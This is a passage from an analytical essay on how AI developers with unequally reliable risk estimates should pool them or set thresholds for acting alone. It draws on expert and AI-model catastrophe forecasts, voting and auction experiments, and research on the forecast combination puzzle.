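A and B show how large the effect can be. A developer's test result x, measured as distance from the limit, has noise variance s, and the developer's honest best guess of that distance is again x / (1 + s). A's best guess is therefore two thirds of its test result, and B's is one third. The table gives the variance of these honest guesses in two situations.

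| Noise variance of the developer's tests | Variance of its honest figures across many different steps | Variance of its honest figures if it repeats the tests on one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (developer A) | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2 (developer B) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| No tests at all | 0 | 0 |

Across many steps, B's figures vary half as much as A's, which makes B look twice as precise when it is really a quarter as precise. Asking the developers to repeat their assessments of a single step does not solve the problem, because A and B then look equally reliable and a developer with a noise variance of 8 looks better than either. A developer that runs no tests is perfectly consistent, so it would get all the weight.

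If someone nevertheless used the scatter across steps to set the weights, A's figure would get one third of the weight and B's two thirds. But A's figure contains two thirds of its test result and B's contains only one third, so the two test results would count equally. This happens whatever the noise variances are, because the weight is proportional to 1 + s and the figure is x / (1 + s). The calculation is therefore a simple average of the test results, although it looks like precision weighting, and in the running example it does worse than relying on A alone.

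If the developers are honest and share the prior, wider scatter in a developer's figures indicates a more precise test, not a less precise one. With a prior variance of 1, honest figures with a variance of v across many steps imply a test precision of v / (1 - v), which correctly gives 2 for A and 0.5 for B. But a developer that reports raw test results or exaggerates would also produce widely varying figures, and it can be distinguished from a well-informed developer only by comparing the figures with what actually happened.

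The partial-information model also explains why forecasters often push an average away from the middle, which is called extremizing. In the formula for two developers with a shared prior, A's stated figure gets a weight of 3 / 3.5 = 0.86 and B's gets 0.43. These weights add up to 1.29, and the prior gets -0.29, so the pooled estimate moves away from the prior. How far it should move depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues recommend averaging for forecasters who work closely together, and more extreme methods for those who study separate sources.

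The 2014 model assumes a prior of one half, so moving an estimate away from the prior also moves it towards 0 or 1. This does not hold for catastrophes, where the prior is lower. If A and B both start at 5% and arrive at 8%, the pooled estimate should be 9.1%. A developer that "extremized" the 8% towards zero would be adjusting it in the wrong direction, which is also the more dangerous one because it understates the risk.

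How much real disagreement comes from missing information, and how much from noise, is an empirical question. In the 2015 paper, Satopää and colleagues tested methods based on each model on probability forecasts of world events and on guesses by 416 students of the weights of 20 people in photographs. The partial-information methods did better on both, even though all the students had seen the same pictures. They attribute this to people using different parts of the same evidence. However, their method requires each forecaster to answer several related questions so that it is possible to work out who knew what, and a group facing a single dangerous step has only one figure from each developer.

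Still, the two explanations overlap. A's and B's test results are noisy, and once each developer has honestly combined its result with the prior, the noise in the result becomes missing information in its belief. Whoever pools the figures mainly needs to find out whether a developer has supplied its test result or its belief.

### Figures that answer different questions

None of this helps if the figures refer to different events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much the exact question matters. In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI would kill, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is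 still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' unconditional answers and four AI models' forecasts of a nearly identical event.

| Forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
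| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no condition (September 2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' medians range from 0.08% to 10%, depending only on the date and the condition. The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher under rapid progress, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. If A quoted the rapid-progress figure for 2050 (5%) and B quoted the slow-progress figure (1%), they might still agree about everything. Their log-odds pool of 3.6% would not be an estimate of the risk under either condition.

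The definition of harm matters even more than the date. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That is about thirty times the unconditional figure for the larger catastrophe over the same period.

Some estimates can be compared but not pooled. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports a researcher's estimate for the next decade. Killing everyone within a decade is a much narrower event than killing a tenth of the population by 2050, so anyone who gives the first more than a 10% chance must give the second at least as much. The researcher therefore disagrees with the median expert's 2%. But the estimate sets only a lower limit on the researcher's answer to the LEAP question, and pooling requires a specific probability.

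The four AI models also disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute takes their unweighted median. This largely avoids the choice between probabilities and log-odds, because both scales put the forecasts in the same order, but it weights every model equally. With only two developers, an unweighted median is the midpoint of their figures, and a median weighted by precision would always be A's figure.

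For a developer about to take a particular step, the p in V = b - p·H should be the risk that this step adds. Even a perfectly pooled LEAP forecast would not measure that risk, because the forecast covers AI development worldwide. The gap between the two scenarios, four percentage points by 2050, comes closer, but it reflects the progress of the whole field, and a single release would presumably account for only a small part of it. If A's 2% were the risk added by its next model and B's 20% the risk from AI as a whole, they might not disagree.

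## Who should hold back when estimates are not shared

Pooling works only if developers exchange their estimates, and sometimes they can't. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium atoms releases more neutrons than it uses up, so an immensely powerful bomb might be possible. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he chose to tell nobody. He could hardly have asked the others for their opinion without revealing the secret. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the case for silence and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

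An actor that doesn't know the others' estimates can still work out how far to trust its own judgment if it knows how reliable the others are.

### Thresholds for unequal actors

Equally reliable actors should all raise their thresholds by the same amount. When reliability differs, each actor needs a threshold of its own, but it should still suppose that all the others hold back, and go ahead only if it then expects V to be positive. An actor whose estimate is exactly at its threshold T_i should be indifferent:

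E[V | x_i = T_i, and x_j < T_j for every other actor j] = 0,

where E stands for the average value of V given everything after the bar. Since the actors all want the same outcome, the best set of thresholds must meet this condition for each of them. Otherwise one actor could improve the result for everyone by changing its own threshold.

For two actors and the usual prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the condition has a fairly simple solution. Let s_A and s_B be the noise variances. If A's estimate is T_A, its best guess at V is T_A / (1 + s_A), and its remaining uncertainty about V has a variance of s_A / (1 + s_A). A can also predict B's estimate. The prediction has the same mean as A's guess at V, and its variance, which we can call d_A², is A's remaining uncertainty plus B's noise:

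d_A² = s_A / (1 + s_A) + s_B.

Supposing that B holds back means cutting off the part of this bell curve that lies above T_B. If the cut is z standard deviations above the mean, the average of what remains lies h(z) standard deviations below the original mean, where

h(z) = φ(z) / Φ(z).

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. A lower B estimate also lowers A's guess at V, though by less, because some of the difference is probably B's noise. A's guess falls by s_A / ((1 + s_A)·d_A) times h(z). At the threshold, this drop must cancel the original guess exactly, which gives

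T_A = (s_A / d_A) · h(z_A), with z_A = (T_B - T_A / (1 + s_A)) / d_A.

Swapping A and B gives the equation for T_B. Each threshold depends on the other, so the easiest method is to guess T_B, calculate T_A, use that to recalculate T_B, and repeat until both values stop changing.

When both developers have a noise variance of 1, the two equations reduce to T = 0.816 × h(0.408 × T). The solution is T = 0.541, which agrees with the 0.54 that Bostrom and colleagues give for two actors.

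When A's noise variance is 0.5 and B's is 2, A's threshold is 0.04 and B's is 2.39. A goes ahead in 49% of cases, almost as often as it would alone, while B goes ahead in only 8%.

To see why B has to be so cautious, suppose its estimate is exactly 2.39. Taken alone, that estimate would make B's best guess at V 0.80, and B would think it 76% likely that A was going ahead too. If A does, the step happens whatever B does, so B's choice matters only in the other 24% of cases, when A's much better test has come out below 0.04. A result that low brings B's best guess down from 0.80 to zero. But when A's estimate is at A's own threshold, A expects B to hold back 94% of the time, so A learns very little by supposing that B does.

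The table compares three pairs of developers. The last four columns give the expected payoff on the same scale as before, where full knowledge of V is worth 0.399.

| Noise variances | Best thresholds (chance of acting) | Each acts on its own sign | More reliable one decides alone | Best thresholds | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.54 (35%) and 0.54 (35%) | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.308 | 0.326 |
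| 0.5 and 2 (A and B) | 0.04 (49%) and 2.39 (8%) | 0.278 | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.337 |
| 0.25 and 4 | 0.00 (50%) and 7.35 (0.05%) | 0.268 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.359 |

In the last row, the noisier developer goes ahead about once in two thousand cases. It might as well not have the option.

Deference therefore works very differently when A and B can't share their estimates. If they can share them, A moves a fifth of the way toward B's estimate, and B moves four fifths of the way toward A's. If they can't, A acts almost as it would if B did not exist, and B leaves nearly everything to A.

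If each developer acts on its own sign, the payoff of 0.278 is exactly the average of what A and B would earn by deciding alone (0.326 and 0.230). B's freedom to act therefore costs as much as tossing a coin to decide which of the two is in charge. (With a prior centred on zero, letting either developer act earns the same as requiring both to agree, and the two payoffs add up to those of A alone and B alone.)

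The best thresholds do much better than that, but they barely improve on letting A decide alone. With two equally reliable developers, thresholds achieve about 60% of the improvement that pooling would make over one developer's judgment, but with A and B they achieve only 13%. Almost all of B's information is in estimates too moderate for B to act on, so it goes unused when B can't report them.

The thresholds also don't always give the same answer as the pool. If A's estimate is -0.5 and B's is 2.5, B goes ahead, and the weighted pool is 0.1, which supports going ahead. If A's estimate is -1 instead, the pool falls to -0.3, but B still goes ahead because it can't see A's estimate. A also goes ahead mistakenly when its estimate is 0.1 and B's is -1, which makes the pool -0.12.

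Seeing that A has held back should not change B's decision, because B already assumed this when it set its threshold. An estimate of 3 is still a reason to go ahead, provided that B was right about A's reliability and threshold.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule that requires no communication: an actor goes ahead only if it thinks a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. This rule doesn't help B if B has only its own estimate to go on, because any positive estimate makes it more likely than not that A's is positive too. B would predict A's approval and go ahead whenever its own estimate is positive, just as a naive actor would. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the rule restrains optimists only if they realise that they are optimists.

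### The swing voter's curse

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) studies a similar problem, an election in which some voters know more than others about which candidate is better. It shows that a less informed voter who is indifferent between the candidates strictly prefers to abstain, even if voting takes no time, effort or money. A vote changes the result only when it makes or breaks a tie, and in that case an uninformed voter may be cancelling the vote of someone who knows which candidate is better.

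The voter in the original result has no reason to favour either candidate, whereas B has some evidence. *Aggregating Information by Voting* is closer to B's situation, because its voters have varying degrees of expertise and each leans towards one policy. Many still ignore their own evidence and abstain, because the other voters are more likely to choose the better policy than the worse one.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, ran the first experimental test, with 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. A die roll selected one of two jars, and each group had to identify which one. Every student privately drew one ball, which had a one in four chance of revealing the right jar and otherwise told them nothing. The students then voted for a jar or abstained. Everyone in the group, including those who had abstained, received 80 cents if the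 majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

All 422 votes by informed students were for the correct jar. When the jars were equally likely, the uninformed students abstained 91% of the time, against a prediction of 100%. This is weak evidence for the theory, since a student who has no idea which jar is right might abstain anyway. In a harder test, one jar was more likely, with a probability of 5/9. A student who considered only the odds would vote for that jar. Under the theory, the student should still abstain, because there is an 82% chance that at least one of the other six students knows the answer. The uninformed students abstained 73% of the time and voted for the more likely jar 20% of the time.

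In other rounds, a computer cast four votes for the likelier jar regardless of the truth. The theory then predicts that uninformed students will vote for the less likely jar 73% of the time, to cancel the computer's votes and let the informed students decide. They did so 58% of the time. Students who voted against their own best guess had probably thought about when their vote would matter, or at least had a good feel for it. But they did so less often than the theory predicts, and they knew the exact chance that each of the others was informed.

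Nobody in that experiment had weak evidence like B's. In *Let the Experts Decide*, Morton and Tyran (2008) studied groups in which every voter had some evidence and everyone knew whose was better. In one version, one voter was right 90% of the time and the other two 65% of the time. If all three vote, the majority is right 83.2% of the time, so the two weaker voters should leave the decision to the expert. In another version, the best voter was right 83% of the time and the other two 79%. A majority of all three is then right 89.9% of the time, so leaving the decision to the best voter would lower accuracy by nearly seven percentage points.

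A group can get stuck in either pattern. If both weaker voters vote, each has reason to continue, since its vote matters only when the other two disagree. If one abstains, the other can change the result only by forcing a tie with the expert, which is broken at random, so it would do better to abstain too and let the expert decide. Each weaker voter therefore has to guess what the other will do.

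When the gap in accuracy was large, the groups mostly let the expert decide, as they should. But when it was small, a significant number of the weaker voters also abstained, even though everyone would have been better off if they had voted. Morton and Tyran also tried a group with two voters who were right 83% of the time and one who was right 79% of the time. If the weakest voter abstains, the other two may tie, and breaking the tie at random is worse than letting someone who is right 79% of the time break it. The group is right 91.2% of the time if everyone votes and 83% if the weakest abstains. They report that people's tendency to defer was strong enough that some abstained even where abstaining was not an equilibrium, meaning that the abstainer could have done better by voting, whatever the others' reasons for acting as they did.

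Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) argue in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* that people who can hand their vote to someone better informed should do so sparingly, even when everybody correctly identifies the experts, because each delegation removes an independent source of information.

The thresholds for A and B reflect the same trade-off. A developer with a quarter of its rival's precision should almost always hold back, but one that is nearly as precise as its rival should behave much more like the equal actors in the first row of the table. If the nearly equal developer always held back, the group would lose most of the difference between 0.282 and 0.308.

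### Bidding against someone who knows more

The voters in these experiments shared a goal, and the students in Battaglini and colleagues' study each had only 75 cents at stake in a group decision. Auctions provide evidence about firms that risk a lot of money, although each firm is trying to profit at the others' expense.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber worked out the theory in 1983 for sealed-bid auctions in which one bidder has private information about the prize and the others know only what is public. An uninformed bidder tends to win when the informed one has found out that the prize is worth little. In equilibrium, the uninformed bidders randomize their bids and make no profit on average, while the informed bidder profits. They can't all stay away, because the informed bidder could then win with a token bid, and one of them would profit by outbidding it. B benefits from a good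 decision whoever makes it, so it has no such reason to take part and can leave the decision to A.

*An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) tested the theory on federal auctions of offshore drainage leases between 1959 and 1969. These leases give drilling rights on tracts next to one where a company has already found a deposit. The owner of the neighbouring tract should know more about the new tract than other companies do. The data strongly support this, as well as the prediction that both kinds of company bid as the equilibrium requires. The less-informed companies had evidently taken account of what winning would imply about the tract's value.

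This is encouraging, but it comes from an industry where firms bid repeatedly and eventually learned what their purchases were worth. The study also found that neighbouring firms coordinated their bids, so the better-informed side did not rely on inference alone.

People do much worse in an unfamiliar setting. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which participants bid for something whose seller knew its value and would accept only a high enough bid. Acceptance was therefore a sign that the value was low. A bidder who fully understood this would have bid about 3.00, and one who ignored it would have bid 3.56, but the average bid was 3.78. In a version where the same neglect makes people bid too little, the average was 0.74 instead of 1.00. In a version with nothing to correct for, it was 2.03, close to the ideal of 2.00. Eagerness to win apparently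 doesn't explain these results by itself, because it would have made people bid too much in all three versions.

### Experiments on unilateral decisions

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) studied the unilateralist's curse in eight main experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some studies presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, or lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played games for money. In every case, any member could impose an event on the whole group, and all members shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

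The participants often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative based on their own information, even when others might know more. They held back somewhat because they did not want to be solely responsible if things went badly, but on balance they still imposed too often. The fear of responsibility made a real difference when only a few people could impose and they knew that the stakes were high.

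Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates one of the games on a computer. A reward is in one of two boxes, with equal probability. The group opens the default box unless at least one member insists on the other. Each member privately receives a hint that is right with some probability between 51% and 100%. The hints differ in reliability, and each member knows only how reliable their own is.

We can work out how good a hint should be before a member acts on it. Treat the strength of the hints as evenly spread between 50% and 100%, and let T be the strength required. A hint of strength T in favour of the other box gives odds of T / (1 - T). If the reward is in the other box, each of the remaining members holds back with probability T². If it is in the default box, the probability is T(2 - T). Supposing that a member holds back therefore multiplies the odds by T / (2 - T). With N members, the best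 threshold is the one that makes the odds even:

T / (1 - T) × (T / (2 - T))^(N - 1) = 1.

The solution is 67% for two members, 74% for three and 97% for fifty. A member of a large group should insist on the other box only when almost certain, because if it were the right choice, one of the many others with hints would probably have acted.

Actual behaviour hardly changed with group size. According to Baldava's formula, fitted to the experimental data, the average participant in a group of three required 76% when the reward was one cent and 80% when it was a dollar. Both are above the ideal of 74%, which fits the finding that small groups with more at stake are relatively cautious. In a group of fifty playing for one cent, the formula gives 77%, far below the 97% needed. These figures are one modeller's approximations, not results stated in the paper, but they suggest that people are generally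 reluctant to act on weak evidence, which is about right in a small group, and don't calculate what it means to be decisive.

Even then, a group whose average member is cautious enough may still be too reckless, because the most lenient member has the most influence on whether the group acts. Individual thresholds in the simulation have a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points, so some members of a three-person group would act on hints of 60%.

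### Does the curse apply to rational actors?

The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse depends on actors being naive, though it is often presented as a problem for any group of well-meaning actors. Suppose each actor receives a signal that a step is either good or bad, and would go ahead if the signal is good. An actor with a good signal should notice that its choice matters only if everyone else's signal was bad. If there are at least three actors and all the signals are equally reliable, it should conclude that the step is probably harmful and hold back. Once everyone understands this, they no longer have reason to follow the rule of acting on their own signal.

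The opposite rule does too. If nobody ever went ahead, supposing that the others held back would reveal nothing about their signals, and an actor with a good signal should trust it. The stable solution is for actors with good signals to go ahead only some of the time. In the post's example, fifteen actors have signals that are right 75% of the time, and each should act on a good signal with a probability of about 15%. (A and B don't need to randomise, because their estimates vary in strength and they can act on the strongest ones.)

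The post does not dispute the mathematics of Bostrom and colleagues, who make much the same argument about decisive actors but doubt that people can follow it. It also doesn't suggest that rational actors do well. In the example with fifteen actors, at least one of them takes a harmful step 43% of the time, and all of them miss a good one 18% of the time. This is much better than naive actors, who would take the harmful step 99% of the time, but a simple majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Adding more rational actors doesn't help much, because the chance of taking a harmful step stays above 42% however large the group becomes.

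The objection is right about what the curse assumes, but it gives little reason to leave rational actors to decide separately if they could vote or talk. How reassuring it is in practice depends on whether real actors behave like the oil companies or like the laboratory participants. The post cites evidence that firms' bidding in federal auctions is impressively rational.

Unequal reliability makes the rational solution harder to reach. Equally reliable actors can all follow the same rule, but A and B need different rules, and each must know which one applies to it. The oil companies could work this out from a map showing who owned the neighbouring tract. AI developers have no comparable way to tell whose estimates are more reliable, and a developer that has missed an important danger may be the one most confident in its tests.

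### When both developers think they are A

Suppose each developer believes its own estimate has a noise variance of 0.5 and its rival's has a variance of 2. Both then use A's threshold of 0.04. Only B is mistaken, but its mistake restores almost all of the curse. The table compares this case with other beliefs the two might hold.

| What the developers believe | Thresholds of A and B | Expected payoff | Chance that a harmful step (V = -1) goes ahead | Chance that a good step (V = 1) goes ahead |
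|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows its own role | 0.04 and 2.39 | 0.327 | 7.8% | 92.7% |
| Both think they are equally reliable | 0.54 and 0.54 | 0.300 | 15.1% | 90.4% |
| Both think they are A | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.281 | 28.5% | 97.8% |
| Both think they are B | 2.39 and 2.39 | 0.117 | 0.8% | 18.5% |

When both think they are A, the payoff is only 0.003 higher than if they had never heard of the curse, even though each has reasoned perfectly from its own belief. Neither would notice anything wrong. B would expect its rival to hold back 92% of the time, and if A held back less often, B could blame A's poor judgment.

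Excessive modesty leads to even worse results in this example. If both developers think they are B, they hardly ever act and miss more than four fifths of the good steps. This comparison depends on a prior that makes large benefits as likely as large harms. If a step's worst outcome were far worse than its best outcome is good, missing an opportunity would matter less, and two developers who both thought they were B might do better than two who both thought they were A.

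If the developers can't tell who is more reliable, they do better to treat each other as equals than to both claim the role of A. Treating each other as equals gives a payoff of 0.300 and cuts the chance of taking the harmful step by almost half. Agreeing that A should decide would raise the payoff to 0.326, and they could do this without knowing anyone's noise variance. Using the exact thresholds adds only about 0.001 more, so nearly all the gain comes from knowing which developer is more reliable rather than by how much.

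## How wrong the weights can be before pooling does harm

Pooling requires a weight for each estimate, not just a ranking of the developers. A and B have had the right weights so far because they knew both noise variances exactly and made independent errors. Real developers would have to guess the variances or estimate them from a few results, and they would probably make some of the same mistakes. If the weights are wrong enough, A does better to ignore B's estimate.

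### Misjudged precision

If A gets a weight of w, the noise variance of the pool is 0.5w² + 2(1 - w)², which is the same as

0.4 + 2.5 × (w - 0.8)².

The first term is the variance under the best weights, and the second is the variance added by using other weights. The error in the weight is squared, so small errors add little variance. A weight on A of 0.7 or 0.9 raises the variance only from 0.4 to 0.425. The pooled estimate has a lower variance than A alone, which has a variance of 0.5, for any weight on A between 0.6 and 1.

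Developers who believe that B's noise variance is r times A's will give A a weight of r / (1 + r). When the true ratio is 4, the pool beats A alone if this weight exceeds 0.6, which happens whenever r is above 1.5. Overestimating the ratio is even safer. Developers who thought B was a hundred times as noisy as A would almost ignore B and still do slightly better than A alone. In general, when the true ratio is R, the pool beats the more precise developer as long as the assumed ratio is above (R - 1) / 2, so getting the ratio wrong by a factor of two is always safe.

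| Assumed noise variance of B, relative to A's | Weight on A | Actual noise variance of the pool | Chance that a harmful step (V = -1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 0.94 | 0.450 | 6.8% |
| 4 times (correct) | 0.80 | 0.400 | 5.7% |
| 2 times | 0.67 | 0.444 | 6.7% |
| 1.5 times | 0.60 | 0.500 | 7.9% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.625 | 10.3% |
| One quarter (ranking reversed) | 0.20 | 1.300 | 19.0% |

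Reversing the ranking is much worse than misjudging the size of the gap. It gives a variance of 1.3, about twice that of the simple average. Pooling is then still more precise than using B alone, which has a variance of 2, but much less precise than using A alone.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes a method that uses only the forecasters' ranking by reliability. Each forecaster's weight is proportional to one divided by its rank, so with two developers, the more reliable one gets two thirds of the weight and the other gets one third. Pooling A and B this way would give a variance of 0.444, more than half of the improvement that the exact weights make over A alone. But if B's variance were more than five times A's, a third of the weight would be too much for B, and using A's estimate alone would be better. The order of reliability therefore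 matters more than the exact size of the gap, but the developers still need some idea of whether the gap is moderate or enormous.

Wrong variances also lead developers to misjudge how accurate the pool is. Developers who swapped the variances of the two estimates would calculate a variance of 0.4 for the pool when it was really 1.3. If they were pooling log-odds, their correction for uncertainty would therefore be too small.

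### Precision estimated from data

Suppose each developer repeats its whole risk assessment several times and reports the average. The scatter among the runs gives a rough estimate of that average's variance, which the developers can put into the usual weighting formula. The statisticians Graybill and Deal proposed this method in 1959. It gives too much weight to a developer whose few runs happen to agree, because that developer's average looks more precise than it is.

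Nie, Sinha and Hedayat (2018), in *Performance of the Graybill–Deal Estimator via Pitman Closeness Criterion*, give the exact condition under which the method is guaranteed to reduce variance. With two sources and normal errors, the pool has a lower variance than either source alone, whatever the true variances are, if and only if both sources have at least eleven observations, or one has exactly ten and the other at least nineteen. With more than two sources, each needs at least eleven, or one may have ten if all the others have at least nineteen.

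The condition is this strict because it has to cover the case where one source is vastly more precise than the other. The noisy source can then barely improve the result, but slightly too much weight on it can still spoil it. A and B need fewer runs. If their averages have noise variances of 0.5 and 2, regardless of the number of runs, the pool's variance with two runs each is 0.722, which is worse than the simple average. It falls to 0.579 with three runs, 0.519 with four and 0.487 with five, the fewest at which the pool beats A alone. With eleven runs, it is 0.431.

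A less demanding test is whether the pooled estimate is closer to the truth than a single source's estimate at least half the time. Nie and colleagues report that pooling two sources always passes this test if each has at least five observations, but may fail with fewer.

Knowing which source is more precise also helps a great deal. Jena, Tripathy and Pal (2021), in *Alternative Estimation of the Common Mean of Two Normal Populations*, give the example of American inspectors who check the octane level of petrol. They take quick readings at the station with a hand-held device and send other samples to a laboratory, which is known to be more precise. Sometimes the hand-held readings scatter less than the laboratory results by chance, and the Graybill-Deal formula gives them more weight. When both sources have the same number of observations, Elfessi and Pal swap the two weights whenever the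 less precise source has the larger one. The corrected estimator always does at least as well as the original.

The gain is large for A and B. With three runs each, the scatter would put them in the wrong order a fifth of the time. Swapping the weights in those cases reduces the pool's variance from 0.579 to 0.453, which is lower than the variance of A alone and lower than that of a pool based on five runs each when the ranking is unknown.

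All of this requires raw test results, not beliefs that already include a prior, and it does nothing to detect bias.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Bates and Granger derived the optimal weights for combining forecasts in 1969. Researchers have since repeatedly found that a simple average does better in practice than weights estimated from past performance, even though economic forecasters have far more data than anyone pooling AI risk estimates. Stock and Watson named this finding the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

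The usual explanation is that the optimal weights are optimal only if they are known. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to the error in estimating weights from limited data. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out the theory. In the simplest case, the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the forecasts themselves. The variance of the pool then rises by

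(variance of the weight) × (variance of the difference between the two forecasts).

For A and B the second factor is 2.5, so this is the earlier penalty averaged over the possible misses. Equal weights also incur a penalty, because 0.5 is not the best weight either. A simple average is therefore more accurate exactly when the estimated weight is typically further from the best weight than 0.5 is.

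A's best weight is 0.8, so a simple average is off by 0.3, and even rough estimates of the weights will usually do better. If two developers instead have noise variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight for the less noisy one is 0.6, and a simple average is off by only 0.1. Perfect weights would then lower the variance by just 4%, from 0.625 to 0.6, and each developer would need about 24 runs before estimated weights outperformed equal ones.

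Claeskens and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated pairs of forecasts with weights estimated from 30 observations. Compared with equal weights, the estimated optimal weights gave an error variance 3–4% higher when the forecasts were about equally accurate, and up to about 15% lower when one was much better.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if there was little to gain from weighting. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, tried to measure that gain using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly forecasts of the American economy since 1968. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all predicted GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. On data not used to estimate the weights, the simple average beat the weighted one in about half of the groups. The forecasters had similar error variances, and every pair had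 positively correlated errors.

They then generated random sets of forecasters with these two features and found that even perfect weights would usually improve on a simple average by less than 5%. But estimating weights for m forecasters from T past observations raises the expected squared error by roughly (m - 1) / T. With seven forecasters and 100 observations, the increase is about 6%, which is larger than nearly all the possible gains. Doubling the number of observations halves the increase, but the smaller increase is still larger than about 90% of the gains.

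Estimated weights do worst when there are many of them. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, combined 119 simple forecasts for each of five American economic series, such as unemployment and consumer prices, and estimated the weights from 480 months of data. When they used ordinary regression, the combined forecast's squared error was between 1.14 and 2.06 times that of the simple average.

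*Forecast combinations* also covers an analysis by Zischke and colleagues, who do not accept the standard explanation. They find that in large samples the variability comes entirely from the individual forecasting models, not from estimating the weights. Developers with only a handful of comparable risk assessments, however, are far from having a large sample.

Recent papers propose ways to estimate better weights or make better use of imperfect ones. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial data that mix two standard forecasting models in known proportions, so that the network can learn to estimate the right weights directly. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) uses the combined forecast's past errors to correct the next forecast, which requires fewer estimates than correcting each forecaster separately. Both approaches need a record of repeated forecasts and their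 outcomes, which a group deciding on one dangerous step does not have.

The puzzle is a good reason for developers who are roughly equal in reliability to use equal weights. It applies much less to A and B, because forecasters in a professional survey tend to be similar in accuracy, and Elliott and Liao built this similarity into their simulations.

### Shrinking the weights towards equality

Developers don't have to choose between their estimated weights and equal ones. They can go part of the way, which statisticians call shrinkage. If ŵ is A's estimated weight, A instead gets

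0.5 + k × (ŵ - 0.5),

where k lies between 0 (a simple average) and 1 (the full estimated weight). If ŵ is right on average, the best choice is

k = d² / (d² + v),

where d is the distance from 0.5 to the true best weight and v is the variance of ŵ. For A and B, d is 0.3. Suppose that ŵ has a standard deviation of 0.3 as well. The full estimated weights and the simple average then do equally badly, both with a variance of 0.625. The best k is one half, and going halfway gives a variance of 0.513, which is much better than either.

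The value of d depends on the true weights, which nobody knows, so forecasters choose k by judgment or from past performance. Diebold and Pauly introduced a version of this in 1990, in which equal weights serve as the prior and the data gradually move the weights away from them. A newer method, the egalitarian lasso, penalises each weight for its distance from equality. When Lee and Lee applied it to their 119 forecasts, the version that adjusted the weights in many small steps had a squared error between 7% lower and 1% higher than the simple average. This is a modest improvement, but ordinary regression on the same forecasts had at worst doubled the error.

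A cruder way to shrink is to weight each developer by one over its standard deviation instead of one over its variance. A would then get two thirds of the weight and B one third. Jena and colleagues cite simulations in which a pool of this kind outperforms the Graybill-Deal method when the two variances are not far apart.

Doubt about the ranking also calls for shrinkage. Imagine that the developers know one of them has a noise variance of 0.5 and the other 2, but are only 75% sure which is which. For each possible weight, they can average the squared error over the two cases. If q is the probability that they have the ranking right, the best weight for the developer they believe to be more precise is

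0.2 + 0.6q.

The best weight for the estimate thought to be more reliable is 0.8 when the person pooling is certain which estimate that is, and 0.5 when they have no idea. At 75% confidence, the best weight is 0.65, and the average squared error is 0.569. Keeping the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at that confidence would give an error of 0.625, no better than a simple average.

Leaving the decision entirely to the developer believed to be better requires even more confidence. It gives a lower average squared error than the simple average only if the group is at least 92% sure of the ranking. The earlier finding that A could decide alone with little loss of accuracy therefore holds only if the group actually picks A. A group that might pick B by mistake should be much more willing to average.

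### Correlated errors

The weights also rest on the assumption that A's and B's errors are independent. *Forecast combinations* warns that forecasters with similar training, similar models and overlapping information tend to make highly correlated errors. AI developers fit this description fairly well because they can use the same public benchmarks and published methods, and they hire from one another.

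The correlation ρ measures how closely two errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if one is always a fixed positive multiple of the other. (It can also be negative, but that is unlikely here.) The variance of the pool gains a third term:

w²σ_A² + (1 - w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 - w)ρσ_Aσ_B.

Setting the derivative to zero gives B a weight of

(σ_A² - ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² - 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

In the running example σ_Aσ_B is 1, so B's weight is (0.5 - ρ) / (2.5 - 2ρ). The weight is 0.2 when the errors are independent, zero when their correlation ρ is 0.5, and negative when ρ is higher.

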